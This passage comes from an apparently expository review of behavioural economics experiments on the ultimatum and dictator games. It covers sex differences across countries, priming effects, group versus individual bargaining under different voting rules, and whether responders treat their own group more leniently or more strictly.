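Women rejected 20% offers somewhat more often than men in Germany and somewhat less often in Egypt. The two countries differed far more in how responders treated hyper-fair offers. Lange and colleagues think Egyptians may have refused these offers to avoid being in debt, but they didn't ask responders for their reasons. The model also implies that more than a fifth of Egyptians refused an equal split. Neither pride nor a wish for equality explains that, so some of these students may have misunderstood the online questions or answered carelessly.

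The samples from the countries also differ in more than culture. The Egyptian students were about six years younger on average and attended a private university, and a fifth of the participants in Germany reported another nationality. But every player followed the same procedure in the same order, so this is a better comparison than one between Razzaque's results and Solnick's.

### Priming affects men and women differently

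The same situation may also affect men and women differently. Flinkenflogel and colleagues tested this with Dutch university students. A short task first encouraged the students to think of themselves either as independent or as connected to other people. They then decided whether to accept €3 out of €10.

In the first study, 226 students spent two minutes writing about either how they differed from their friends and family or what they had in common with them, while a control group skipped the task. In the two later studies, with 180 students each, participants read an altered version of their university's mission statement that stressed either independence, personal opinions and being unique, or honesty, equality and being social.

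| Share refusing the 30% offer | Women, independent | Women, connected | Men, independent | Men, connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: friends and family | 63% | 33% | 54% | 53% |
| Study 2: mission statement, on campus | 73% | 62% | 49% | 77% |
| Study 3: mission statement, in the laboratory | 71% | 51% | 49% | 69% |

In the control group of the first study, men and women refused at about the same rate, roughly 57%. In all three studies, women refused less often after being primed to think about connection, though the difference was not significant in the second. Thinking about friends and family didn't change how often men refused, but more of them refused after reading that students should be social and treat each other as equals.

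Flinkenflogel and colleagues explain this by arguing that women respond more to close personal relationships, which make conflict less attractive, while men respond more to membership of a larger group. A reminder of the group's rules would therefore make a low offer look to men like a violation that deserves punishment. But the researchers had predicted that the mission statement would make men reject offers less often, and they came up with the punishment explanation after seeing the opposite. The third study was therefore an important test. It found the same difference between men's and women's reactions, although the effect on men alone was not significant in the main analysis.

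Combining the raw counts from the two mission-statement studies gives firmer results. Among men, 51 of 70 refused after the connected version and 34 of 70 after the independent one. Among women, 62 of 110 refused after the connected version and 79 of 110 after the independent one. Chance alone would rarely produce such opposite shifts. It is unclear how far they extend beyond Dutch students and a single offer from a fictitious proposer, with only 30 cents at stake in the two studies that paid.

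In the earlier priming experiment in Guangzhou, students accepted more offers after collectivist priming than after individualist priming. The Dutch women did too, but the Dutch men did not. The average effect of priming may therefore depend on the task and on how many men and women take part.

### How large a difference would these experiments detect?

Most of these experiments are too small to show whether men and women differ by a few percentage points. In Jena, individual offers had a standard deviation of about 13 points, and each pairing of sexes had 16 proposers. At that size, the averages of two pairings must differ by about 9 points to be significant at the 5% level. If the true gap is 3 points, a study this small will usually miss it, and any significant estimate will be at least three times the true size. Detecting a 3-point gap reliably takes about 300 men and 300 women.

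Researchers also make many comparisons, so some sex differences may appear by chance. Two sexes in two roles make four pairings, which allow six comparisons of offers and six of responses. If those 12 tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 46% of the time. They overlap, so the chance is somewhat lower, but adding countries, rounds or information about the partner raises it. Dufwenberg and Gneezy have also asked whether researchers are less likely to report or publish results that show no sex difference. If they are, the published studies will exaggerate how often men and women differ.

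The contradictory results are consistent with a small average difference between men and women. In the second field project, sex had no significant effect on the offers of 428 proposers. If about half of them were women, an average gap of 4 points or more would probably have been visible. Men could still offer more in some societies and women in others, because those differences would cancel out in the average. The dictator games among the Mosuo and in Egypt and Germany make this plausible for giving. For ultimatum offers and rejections, the apparent reversals between countries come from a handful of people in southern Europe and confounded comparisons in Pakistan.

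## Do groups that discuss the decision play differently from individuals?

Apart from the student groups in Chengdu, nearly all the players described so far decided alone. But families, company boards and governments often bargain as groups.

In *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*, Bornstein and Yaniv describe three ways a joint decision might differ from an individual one.

Groups might be more competitive than individuals. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate, groups cooperate less. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews several possible reasons. Members may support one another in being selfish or expect other groups to be greedy, and nobody can hold any one member responsible. If groups are more competitive in the ultimatum game, they should offer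 less and resent low offers more, so more deals should fail.

Groups might instead be more strategic. Some individuals may offer half because it is the obvious answer, but in a discussion, one member may point out that a responder who refuses a low offer gets nothing. Groups tend to outperform individuals on problems whose answer people recognise as right once somebody says it. If people recognise the argument for low offers in the same way, groups should offer less and accept smaller offers.

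Groups might instead be closer to the shared norm. Suppose each person's idea of a reasonable offer equals the local norm plus a personal error with variance σ². If three people average their ideas, the mean stays the same but the variance falls to σ²/3. Groups should therefore offer as much as individuals on average, but proposers and responders should disagree less often.

For example, suppose σ is 10 percentage points and responders refuse any offer more than 10 points below what they consider reasonable. If the errors are normally distributed, individuals will reject about 24% of offers and groups about 11%. The argument depends on responders tolerating small gaps. If they refused every offer below their own figure, individuals and groups would both reject half of all offers, because the proposer's figure is equally likely to be above or below the responder's.

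| If groups are | Their offers should be | The share of all offers rejected should be |
|---|---|---|
| More competitive | Lower | Higher |
| More strategic | Lower | The same or lower |
| Closer to the norm | The same | Lower |

### Two experiments in Israel

Bornstein and Yaniv ran two experiments, each with 80 male students. In each, ten pairs of individuals and ten pairs of three-person groups played the game once. The proposing group talked face to face and agreed on an offer, and the responding group then discussed whether to accept it. Nobody told the groups how to reach a decision. In the first experiment, individuals divided about $17 and groups about $51, so the amount per person was the same. In the second, proposers sealed their offers in envelopes so that the experimenter who carried them couldn't see the amounts.

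| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: mean offer | 48.6% | 39.2% |
| Experiment 1: offers rejected | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Experiment 2: mean offer | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Experiment 2: offers rejected | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Groups asked to keep 60.8% of the stake in the first experiment and 66.6% in the second, while individuals asked to keep 51.4% and 56.4%. Across both experiments, 12 of the 20 individuals offered exactly half, compared with six of the 20 groups. Nine groups offered 30% or less, but only one individual did. Offers were about 5 percentage points lower in the second experiment, which had extra secrecy, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

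Bornstein and Yaniv conclude that groups are more strategic than individuals. Their results do count against the averaging argument, both because groups offered less and because their offers varied more. Averaging should have cut the variance of offers to a third, but the groups' variance was 2.6 times the individuals' in the first experiment and 1.3 times in the second.

It is harder to rule out that groups are more competitive. Groups and individuals each rejected one offer in 20 games, but that result is compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%, so the equal counts are weak evidence that the two behave alike. Groups also accepted all nine offers of 30% or less, which is more informative because it would be unlikely if they normally refused more than about 28% of such offers. But only one individual received an offer that low, and he refused 20%, which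 three groups accepted. One individual's decision is too little evidence to establish that groups are more tolerant than individuals, and Kugler and colleagues say only that groups "possibly" accepted less.

The evidence for a difference in offers is stronger. Combining the experiments gives a gap of about 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 16. But all the players were male students in one country. Bornstein and Yaniv recruited only men to reduce random variation and because men were easier to find at the time. Groups that include women might behave differently. In dictator games, Dufwenberg and Muren found that the most generous three-person groups had two men and one woman.

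Kirchkamp and Vollstädt (2013), in *Bargaining with Two-Person-Groups*, raise another problem with Bornstein and Yaniv's experiment. Group members met and talked, but both sides also went from one person to three. A group may have offered less because its members had discussed the offer or because they were facing another group. Bornstein and Yaniv suggest that proposers may have thought they needed to satisfy only a majority of the responders.

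### How a voting rule alone changes rejections

A group can accept more or fewer offers than its members would alone, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three responders each independently accept an offer with probability p. The group accepts with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) under majority rule, p³ if all three must accept, and 1 − (1 − p)³ if one acceptance is enough.

| Chance that each person accepts | Majority rule | All three must accept | One acceptance is enough |
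|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% | 97.3% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 72.9% | 99.9% |

Majority rule makes a group more likely than an individual to accept offers that most people accept and less likely to accept offers that most people refuse. Each of the other two rules shifts acceptance in a single direction, whatever the offer.

Elbittar, Gomberg and Sour (2011), in *Group Decision-Making and Voting in Ultimatum Bargaining*, work out what a selfish proposer should do about this. Raising an offer slightly is worthwhile if it increases the chance of acceptance by a larger proportion than it reduces the proposer's own share. Let r be the chance that one responder refuses. For a small fall in r, the proportional rise in the chance of acceptance, per unit of the fall, is

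- 1/(1 − r) with a single responder
- 3/(1 − r) if all three must accept
- 6r/((1 − r)(1 + 2r)) under majority rule
- 3r²/(1 − r³) if one acceptance is enough.

When all three responders must accept, a higher offer improves the odds three times as much as it does with a single responder, so proposers should offer more. When one acceptance is enough, a higher offer always helps less than it would with a single responder, so they should offer less. Under majority rule, a higher offer helps as much as it does with a single responder when each responder has a 25% chance of refusing. A proposer whose best offer to an individual carries a lower risk of refusal than that should offer a majority-rule group less, and one whose best offer carries a higher risk should offer the group more.

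### Testing the rules in Mexico City

Elbittar and colleagues tested these predictions with 346 undergraduates in Mexico City. Some played one against one, and the rest played in groups of three under one of the three voting rules. Everyone played ten rounds, with new partners or groups each time. In the group games, each proposer entered an offer, the computer picked one of the three at random, and the responders voted separately. Group members never talked or learned who the others were, so the design isolates the voting rule from any effect of discussion.

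The responders' results were close to those calculated from the formulas. The table covers offers of 30 to 34%, and the last column shows what the formulas give for the votes responders cast.

| Rule | Individual votes to refuse | Groups that refused | Predicted from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 24% | 3 of 15 (20%) | 15% |
| All must accept | 40% | 12 of 15 (80%) | 78% |
| One acceptance is enough | 54% | 3 of 19 (16%) | 16% |

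The groups in which one acceptance was enough contained the most people who wanted to refuse, yet they refused least often.

Across all offers, groups rejected 29% when everyone had to accept and 18% under majority rule, while individuals rejected 15%. When one acceptance was enough, groups rejected at most 10%. The published figure of 15% for these groups can't be right, because it includes nine rejections of offers between 45 and 49%. Each rejection needed three votes, and responders cast only three votes in total against such offers.

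Elbittar and colleagues also conclude that people vote in a group as they would respond alone, because the voting rule had no significant effect on individual votes for offers of the same size. This conclusion is less certain, since individuals playing alone refused 23% of offers between 25 and 39%, whereas group members voted against 30 to 38% of them, depending on the rule. The statistical model also estimates more refusals among group members, but it is too imprecise to confirm or exclude a sizeable difference. Protest votes might explain the higher refusal rate when one acceptance is enough, since a vote to refuse then rarely decides the outcome. They can't explain it when all three members must accept, because a single vote to refuse then blocks the deal.

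Proposers adjusted their offers to how many responders had to accept. They offered 44% on average when all three had to accept, compared with 40% to individuals, though this difference is significant only if the analysis excludes three proposers who had misunderstood what an offer was. When one acceptance was enough, offers started no lower than those to individuals but fell by about 7 percentage points over the ten rounds, compared with about 1 point in the one-on-one game.

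Average offers to majority-rule groups were also 40%. To test the more detailed prediction, Elbittar and colleagues had 24 proposers play against both individuals and majority-rule groups. As predicted, proposers who made low or high offers in one setting tended to make less extreme offers in the other. But this would happen even if the rule had no effect. A proposer's average over ten rounds is partly due to chance, so people with unusually high or low averages in one game will tend to be closer to the middle in another.

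Kugler and colleagues describe these results as similar to those of Bornstein and Yaniv, but the similarity is limited. Proposers offered groups more, less or the same depending on the responders' voting rule. Being in a group did not by itself make proposers less generous.

### Do proposers take the rule into account?

An earlier study found that they didn't. In *Ultimatum Bargaining with a Group*, Messick and colleagues (1997) had one person make an offer to a committee of five. The offer had to satisfy every member in one condition and at least one member in another. If each member had a 70% chance of accepting an offer, the committee would accept it 17% of the time under the first rule and 99.8% under the second, so proposers should have made very different offers.

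In the first experiment, the rule had no effect on offers. In the second, Messick and colleagues made the rule and its consequences more obvious, but proposers still didn't choose the offers that would have earned the most. In the third, they found that proposers overlooked what the rule implied and struggled to judge accurately what other people would accept. Elbittar and colleagues caution that the samples were small, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the rule had no effect.

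The students in Mexico City may have done better because they played ten rounds and saw how the groups voted each time. Elbittar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Grosskopf in which a group could reject an offer only if all its members agreed. Proposers didn't exploit this at first, but eventually learned to offer such groups less than they offered individuals.

But people don't always need experience to change how they play. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, divided 256 students in Finland into fixed groups of one proposer and three responders. Each responder could pay into a common pot, and the more they paid in total, the more likely the proposer was to be blocked, losing that round's share. Proposers kept 34% of the points on average when blocking was easy and 48% when it was hard. The difference appeared as soon as players learned that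 proposers could be blocked, before any had been.

The participants in Finland saw graphs of how payments affected the chance of success, which probably made the threat easier to grasp than an abstract voting rule. Unlike in the usual game, responders kept the points they had received and not spent, even when they blocked the proposer. The experiment therefore shows that proposers respond to a clear collective threat, but it is weaker evidence of how many low offers a group would refuse if its members lost their own shares by refusing.

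A stricter decision rule doesn't necessarily lead to more failed deals, because proposers can adjust. In *On the Impact of Quotas and Decision Rules in Ultimatum Collective Bargaining* (Feicht, Grimm and colleagues, 2015), one person proposed how to divide €100 between themselves and two groups of three. A committee of three then accepted or refused for everyone. There were 16 games under each combination of rules.

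| Committee | Rule | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Members of both groups | Unanimity | 16 of 16 |
| Members of both groups | Majority | 13 of 16 |
| Members of one group only | Unanimity | 10 of 16 |
| Members of one group only | Majority | 14 of 16 |

(The counts for majority rule follow from the published average payoffs.)

When committees had to decide unanimously, the acceptance rate was highest if both groups had a veto and lowest if only one group sat on the committee. When both had a veto, proposers gave them nearly equal amounts, and everyone accepted. When only one group sat on the committee, it was unclear what the other group should get. Some committees rejected proposals that gave the absent group nothing, while others rejected proposals that treated both groups equally.

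Feicht and colleagues then let the proposer and the committee chat for five minutes beforehand, and committees accepted all 34 proposals. However, the chat sessions took place in Düsseldorf and the others in Nuremberg over a year earlier, so the participants may have differed too. Talking to the other side also differs from discussing an offer within one's own group, because it lets proposers find out what the committee will accept, whereas an internal discussion can only help them guess.

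### Whose view prevails in the discussion?

In a 1997 study, Robert and Carnevale found that groups of two and four offered less than individuals, and that the most competitive member's offer was the best predictor of the group's offer. This suggests that members don't have equal influence. If groups averaged the offers their members favoured, or settled on the middle one, they wouldn't offer much less than individuals.

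The table uses Bornstein and Yaniv's data to estimate how much difference this could make. It shows what randomly formed groups of three would have offered under two possible rules, assuming their members started with the same range of views as the 20 individuals who played alone.

| | Mean offer | Offers of half or more |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, actual | 46.1% | 70% |
| Groups adopting the middle member's offer | 47.6% | 78% |
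| Groups adopting the lowest member's offer | 39.1% | 34% |
| Groups, actual | 36.3% | 30% |

If the least generous member always prevailed, that would account for about 7 of the 10 percentage points between individuals and groups. In responding groups, the member who cares most about money is usually the one who wants to accept. If that person prevails, the group will accept any offer that at least one member would accept, so it will reject very few. Both results that Bornstein and Yaniv attribute to better understanding could therefore occur without anyone understanding the game better. The calculation uses only 20 individual offers, so the close match may be partly luck.

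But discussion probably changes some minds. When Robert and Carnevale's participants later played again as individuals, their offers remained low, which wouldn't happen if the other group members had merely given in to one insistent member. Kugler and colleagues note that members may have become more selfish or begun to expect responders to accept less. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, and it didn't test groups as responders.

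In *Group polarization in the team dictator game reconsidered*, Luhan, Kocher and Sutter had the same people play the dictator game alone and in groups of three. The groups gave less, and the most selfish member had the most influence. Recipients in this game can't reject what they are given, so a better idea of what responders will accept can't be the only reason groups offer less in the ultimatum game.

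However, an earlier experiment by Cason and Mui found that pairs gave more than individuals. Luhan and colleagues suggest several reasons why the results differ. People may find it harder to hide behind one other person than behind two. Cason and Mui's pairs also talked face to face and collected their money at the front of the room, whereas the later groups communicated by computer. People may be more reluctant to argue for selfishness when others can see who they are. But Bornstein and Yaniv's groups also talked face to face and still made low offers, so being visible to one's own group isn't enough to prevent low offers.

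The comparison also depends on how researchers measure what people want before the discussion. *Are group members less inequality averse than individual decision makers?* (He and Villeval, 2017) reports that people disliked inequality more in their first proposals to a group than when they decided alone. An earlier version of the paper reports that final team decisions showed less dislike of inequality than those first proposals, but were no more selfish than the decisions of isolated individuals. It suggests that members asked for more equality than they wanted because they expected the others to be selfish. Comparing only first proposals with final decisions would therefore lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that discussion had made people more selfish.

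In that study, members with middling preferences, rather than the most selfish members, had the most influence. Influence plausibly depends on the task and on how the group has to reach agreement, but no single experiment has varied enough of these conditions to show when a selfish member prevails.

People may also act differently just because their choice is part of a group's choice. El Zein, Seikus and colleagues (2019), in *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation*, told 150 participants that the computer would sometimes average their offer with those of two other people. Participants did not discuss their offers with anyone, and the computer generated all the other players' choices. They offered less when they believed they were contributing to a group offer.

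El Zein and colleagues think that sharing responsibility makes it easier to be unfair, though they acknowledge that their design can't establish this. Strategy could also explain the behavior. Someone who wants the final offer to be 40% and expects the other two to enter 45% each should enter 30%, which brings the average to 40%. That person would look less generous in a group than alone, despite wanting the same final offer.

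### Results that don't fit

Kugler and colleagues conclude from experiments on many games that groups usually play more like the selfish, calculating player of game theory than individuals do. In the ultimatum game, the evidence for this is stronger for offers than for responses. One of the exceptions in their review is a closely related game in which one side decides how much of the other's money to take, and the other can destroy that money before it is taken. Bosman, Hennig-Schmidt and van Winden found no difference between individuals and groups in that game, even though the groups could talk.

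Kirchkamp and Vollstädt added people without discussion in a game of alternating offers, in which a responder who refuses makes the next proposal and the stake shrinks with each delay. Proposers bargaining one against one asked to keep 59% on average in their first offer. They asked for 57% when each side also had a silent partner who received the same payment, and 55% when two responders both had to accept. Everyone played one against one first, so experience may have lowered the later demands. But the results show no sign that having a partner alone makes people greedier, so discussion may be what does.

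The master's thesis *Joint decision-making and punishment in the repeated Ultimatum Game* (Ghorab, 2024) reports a result that seems to contradict Bornstein and Yaniv. Forty people each responded to 20 offers alone, then 20 in pairs that decided together by chat, then 20 more alone. They believed the proposer was human, but it was an algorithm that adjusted its offers to their responses. Offers were highest while people decided in pairs, and Ghorab infers that pairs held out for more.

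This is weak evidence that groups are tougher, since everyone completed the three stages in the same order and the pairs didn't earn significantly more. It is also consistent with groups being strategic, because a responder who cares only about money may refuse a low offer to get a better one from the same proposer later.

Two decades after Bornstein and Yaniv's experiments, Vollstädt and Böhm (2018) still considered it unclear which tendency prevails, because earlier experiments could hardly tell them apart (*Are groups more competitive, more selfish-rational or more prosocial bargainers?*). Researchers would need to show individuals and groups the same low offers to distinguish these tendencies in the ultimatum game, because proposers rarely make such offers to individuals.

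### The missing comparison between countries

None of the ultimatum experiments that Kugler and colleagues review, and none of the later ones above, used the same procedure to compare individuals with groups in more than one country. Hennig-Schmidt and her colleagues compared three-person teams in Germany and China in a game of alternating offers but, as Kirchkamp and Vollstädt point out, did not compare teams with individuals. Takemura and Yuki found that Japanese groups were also more competitive than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma. That suggests the effect isn't confined to Western countries, but players in that game don't make or reject offers.

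This gap limits what we can say about whether the effect of group discussion varies by culture. Israeli groups offered about 10 points less than Israeli individuals. Discussion might have a smaller effect where people agree more strongly that half is the proper offer, or a larger one where they are reluctant to contradict a forceful member. Comparing Israeli groups with Mexican ones wouldn't settle this, because the Israeli groups discussed their decisions and the Mexican groups only voted.

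An experiment to test whether the effect of discussion differs between countries would need many participants. Suppose discussion lowers offers by 10 percentage points in one country and 5 in another, and that offers have a standard deviation of 10 points in each condition. Detecting that difference between countries with 80% probability at the 5% level would take about 125 pairs of individuals and 125 pairs of three-person groups in each country, or 2,000 people in total. Bornstein and Yaniv's two experiments had 160 participants combined.

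## Do people reject more or less when the proposer belongs to their own group?

There are two opposed predictions about how a responder who decides alone will treat a low offer from a member of their own group. One is that the responder will favour the group and forgive the low offer. *The ingroup bias in dictator- and ultimatum games* (Vyas, Diaz-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) describes two theories that lead to this prediction. In social identity theory, people take part of their sense of who they are from their groups, so they prefer to think well of other members. In the theory of bounded generalised reciprocity, a group is a network whose members exchange favours, so members benefit from being known for treating each other well. Rejecting an offer also destroys money that would otherwise have stayed in the group.

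The other prediction is that people reject low offers more often when the proposer belongs to their own group, to enforce its norms. People expect better treatment from their own group, so a low offer from a member is a worse breach than the same offer from an outsider. Psychologists call harsher treatment of deviant members the black sheep effect.

A small change to the Fehr–Schmidt model shows how favouritism would work. Suppose the responder also values each unit of the proposer's money at g. Accepting an offer x below one half is then worth x − a(1 − 2x) + g(1 − x), and the lowest acceptable offer becomes

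(a − g)/(1 − g + 2a).

With a = 0.5, raising g from 0 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 25% to about 21%. Norm enforcement would raise the threshold, because a responder would mind the inequality more (a higher a) when a member of the group caused it.

### Evidence that people are stricter with their own group

McLeish and Oxoby (2011), in *Social interactions and the salience of social identity*, prompted some ultimatum game players to think of an identity they shared with the people they would meet, prompted others to think of one that set them apart, and gave the rest no such prompt. Players who thought of a shared identity cooperated the most and demanded the most, while those who thought of a distinct identity did both the least.

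This fits norm enforcement, since people seem to have held their own group to a higher standard and met it themselves. But more deals didn't necessarily fail. In a hypothetical case where the prompt raised offers from 40% to 45% and minimum acceptable offers from 30% to 35%, the typical offer would still be accepted. Only a low offer between the two minimums, such as 32%, would be rejected inside the group but accepted outside it.

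*Identity, Cooperation, and Punishment* (2007) reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers on what provokes punishment. Teams of five to seven people spent half an hour answering 20 questions together. One team got questions from an entrance exam for graduate school, while the other had to match animals with the names for groups of them, such as geese with "gaggle". Each member earned $10 if their team got at least ten right and $5 otherwise. Each team then saw the other's questions and score, and the players played a simple bargaining game in pairs. They punished members of their own team more when those members had disparaged the team's norms. They also cooperated more with their own team when the other team rated it lower than they rated it themselves.

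Mendoza, Lane and Amodio reported the best-known evidence for norm enforcement in the ultimatum game itself, in three studies published in 2014. Responders rejected more offers from their own group than from another group, but only when the offers were slightly unfair. The pattern appeared both when groups were defined by race and when they were defined by college. In the college groups, it was stronger among people who identified strongly with their college.

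In *Minimal group identity and gender in ultimatum games*, Chaserant (2006) found a hint of the same thing in groups that meant almost nothing, which psychologists call minimal groups. She divided 48 students at random but told them she had sorted them by their taste in abstract painting, into admirers of Gérard Schneider and admirers of Thibault de Reimpré. Each student then received an offer of 30 or 50% of €20, supposedly from another student. Admirers of Schneider refused four of the six 30% offers that came from their own group. On average, they had expected 48% from their own group and 38% from the other, so a 30% offer was a much bigger disappointment when it came from a fellow admirer.

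But the admirers of de Reimpré refused only one offer, which came from the other group. Chaserant suggests that the name Schneider created a sense of belonging and the name de Reimpré did not. That is possible, but with six people in each condition, chance is at least as good an explanation.

### Evidence that people are stricter with outsiders

Chaserant was trying to repeat a 1995 experiment that had given the opposite result. In that experiment, Kramer, Shah and Woerner offered 110 MBA students from two rival American business schools either half of $25 or 30% of it ($7.50). Everyone offered half accepted. Among those offered 30%, 25% refused when the offer came from their own school, and 57% refused when it came from the rival school. The students also judged the rival's $7.50 offer less fair and more exploitative than the same offer from their own school. If the conditions were of equal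 size, each percentage comes from about 28 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 8 to 56 percentage points, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

Other natural divisions have produced similar results. Chaserant describes a 1986 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues in which psychology students demanded higher minimum offers from commerce students than from one another. *Prosociality, Political Identity, and Redistribution of Earned Income* reports that registered members of British political parties demanded less from people who shared their political identity.

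Kubota and colleagues found in 2013 that American responders accepted more offers, and lower ones, from White proposers than from Black proposers. Rejecting an offer meant giving up money, so this discrimination cost the responders something. The result is only partly evidence about in-groups, because only White responders who do this are favouring their own group. Asian responders who do it are treating Black people worse than White people, but neither group is their own.

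In *Does Competition Really Bring Out the Worst?*, Diekhof, Wittmer and Reimers had male football fans respond to offers from supporters of their own team and of three others. Rejections rose with the distance and enmity between the teams. When the fans could also win a bonus for their group, they rejected many more of the fairly equal offers from other teams' supporters and fewer of the unfair offers from their own. The round without the bonus always came first, so some of the change may reflect practice. The bonus also gave fans a reason to be loyal to their group, so accepting its unfair offers may not have been a sign of forgiveness.

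In *Endogenous testosterone correlates with parochial altruism in relation to costly punishment*, Reimers, Kappo and colleagues (2019) tested whether men would behave this way without a long-standing rivalry. They gave 61 male students in Hamburg a seven-second maze task and assigned them to a "fast" or "slow" group, supposedly based on how far they got. Each man then responded to 40 offers, half from each group, and earned money according to his decisions. The men rejected unfair offers (10 to 30%) about 11 percentage points more often when the offers came from the other group.

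In a second experiment, in the election year of 2017, 34 men ranked six German political parties and then received offers from supporters of each. They refused unfair offers significantly more often from supporters of the parties they had ranked fourth, fifth and sixth than from supporters of their favourite. They refused unfair offers from supporters of their second and third choices about as often as those from supporters of their favourite, so they seem to have treated a political camp, rather than a single party, as their in-group.

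Reimers and colleagues were mainly interested in testosterone. In the maze experiment, the gap for unfair offers was 18 points among men with above-average levels and 5 points among the rest. That difference isn't significant when the men are split into two groups (p = 0.08), but it is when the analysis uses each man's exact level. In the political experiment, the corresponding effect was not significant. The evidence that men reject outsiders more is therefore stronger than the evidence that testosterone contributes much to this tendency.

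### Do generous people favour their own group more?

Zhang, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The influence of social value orientation and group relations on fairness norms*, tested whether the answer depends on social value orientation, which is how much weight a person puts on other people's outcomes when dividing something. They used a questionnaire to class 24 Chinese students as pro-social and 22 as pro-self, then assigned each student to a red or blue group. The students accepted or rejected 15 offers from each group, five each of 10%, 30% and 50%.

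Overall, the students refused 36% of offers from their own group and 42% of offers from the other. The difference came from the pro-social students. When offered 30%, they refused 12.5% of the time if the offer came from their own group and 44% of the time if it came from the other. That gap is about as wide as the one between the business schools. Pro-self students refused almost equally often whichever group made the offer.

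Vyas and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a sample 17 times as large and didn't find it. If the pattern were real, it would mean that people who care about fairness apply it less evenly than selfish people do. The researchers recruited eurozone residents online, sorted them by their real preferences among paintings, and had each of them divide €10 with someone who shared their taste, someone who didn't, and someone whose taste they didn't know. They registered their predictions in advance and analyzed offers from 795 people and responses from 774.

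| Partner | Mean dictator offer | Mean ultimatum offer | Mean minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 39.6% | 47.9% | 31.6% |
| Other group | 34.8% | 46.3% | 33.1% |
| Group unknown | 35.1% | 46.2% | 33.0% |

Responders were more lenient with their own group, but only by about 1.5 percentage points (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.8 to 2.2, which excludes zero). If minimums change in steps of €1, a difference this size would arise if about one person in seven asked a member of their own group for €1 less and everyone else treated both groups the same. In the model above, a g of only about 0.06 would produce this difference, meaning that responders valued a euro held by a fellow member at six cents.

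Social value orientation made no detectable difference to this leniency. The acceptance rates in Zhang and colleagues' experiment can be converted to minimum acceptable offers, because the area between the two acceptance curves equals the difference in average minimums. If acceptance changes steadily between the offers they tested, their pro-social students had minimums about 8 points lower for their own group. About 70% of the people in the larger study were also pro-social, yet its average gap was less than a fifth as large, so the smaller experiment probably exaggerated the effect.

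Most experiments compare insiders only with outsiders, so their results can't separate kindness to one group from hostility to the other. In this experiment, people treated strangers of unknown taste just as they treated the other group (last row of the table). This suggests that they mildly preferred their own group, with no sign of hostility to the other. The balance could easily be different among rival football fans.

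### What might reconcile the results

Group membership can make a visible difference only for mid-sized offers, because almost nobody refuses half and most people refuse 10% from anyone. Zhang and colleagues' students took longest to answer the 30% offers, which suggests that these were the hardest to decide on. *Victim Sensitivity and Proposal Size Modulate the Ingroup Favoritism*, an experiment with students from the same or different universities, also found that leniency depended on the size of the offer. But size can't explain why studies disagree about the direction of the effect, since Mendoza and colleagues found stricter treatment of the in-group in the same middle range where Kramer and colleagues found more lenient treatment.

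Whether the groups are real or arbitrary doesn't fully explain the conflicting results either. People treated outsiders more harshly when the groups were business schools, football teams or political parties, but in Mendoza and colleagues' studies of race and college, they treated insiders more harshly. Two American studies of race, published a year apart, found opposite results. Vyas and colleagues also list earlier experiments with arbitrary groups that found harsher treatment of outsiders and others that found harsher treatment of insiders.

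Strength of identification with the group looks like a more promising explanation, but it seems to amplify whichever tendency already exists. In the college study, strong identification went with more punishment of insiders. Football fans presumably identify with their team at least as strongly, but they punished outsiders. One difference is that the fans had opponents. When two groups compete, a low offer from the other side can look like an attack, and responders may care less about their own side's standards. Rivalry would also fit the business school results, though no experiment seems to have varied rivalry and identification separately.

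People might also choose differently when the choices are real, since being loyal or strict in a hypothetical case costs them no money. Chaserant's later sessions allow a direct check, because responders in 71 pairs, again sorted by painter, first stated a minimum acceptable offer and then answered a real one.

| Offers from | Would have been refused under the stated minimum | Actually refused |
|---|---|---|
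| Own group | 18 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Other group | 17 of 35 | 7 of 35 |

(The counts follow from her published percentages.)

As in other experiments, people refused more often when they stated a minimum in advance, but this didn't create a bias towards either group. There were so few refusals, however, that the experiment could have missed a true gap of 15 points in either direction.

Chaserant reports that women in the Schneider group punished low offers from their own group more, while men in that group forgave them. But the women refused only one of 12 offers from their own group and two of 10 from the other. Because the pattern depends on a single refusal, it shouldn't count as support for norm enforcement.

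The results of the other studies don't differ by payment either. Vyas and colleagues paid people for decisions that affected real partners, whereas Reimers and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used invented proposers, and all three found that people were more lenient towards their own group. The incentives in the largest study were also weaker than they look, because it paid for only one of the three responder decisions and averaged that payment with the earnings from a proposer decision. Refusing a real offer of €3 therefore reduced a responder's expected earnings by 50 cents.

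None of these four factors explains the disagreement on its own. Zhang and colleagues cite reviews that find leniency towards the in-group more common than the black sheep effect, and the result of the large registered experiment is consistent with this. Favouritism is therefore the better guess for an average responder, though the effect is likely to be small. Norm enforcement may still outweigh favouritism where members know they are breaking a clear group standard, as in the 2007 team experiment, but arbitrary groups formed ten minutes earlier have few if any such standards.

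### Do proposers offer their own group more?

Proposers might favour their own group out of goodwill, but the threat of rejection gives even prejudiced proposers a reason to treat outsiders decently. Stagnaro, Dunham and Rand therefore predicted, in *Profit versus prejudice*, that the bias would be smaller in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. They tested this with 3,546 people, grouped by their position on abortion. Dictators gave clearly more to people on their own side, but this favouritism almost disappeared in the ultimatum game.

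The results from Vyas and colleagues support Stagnaro and colleagues, although Vyas's team had expected the opposite, reasoning that people who depend on one another would invest more in their own group. Dictators gave the in-group 4.8 percentage points more than the out-group, but ultimatum proposers offered the in-group only 1.7 points more. The possibility of rejection raised offers to the in-group by about 8 points and to the out-group by about 11.

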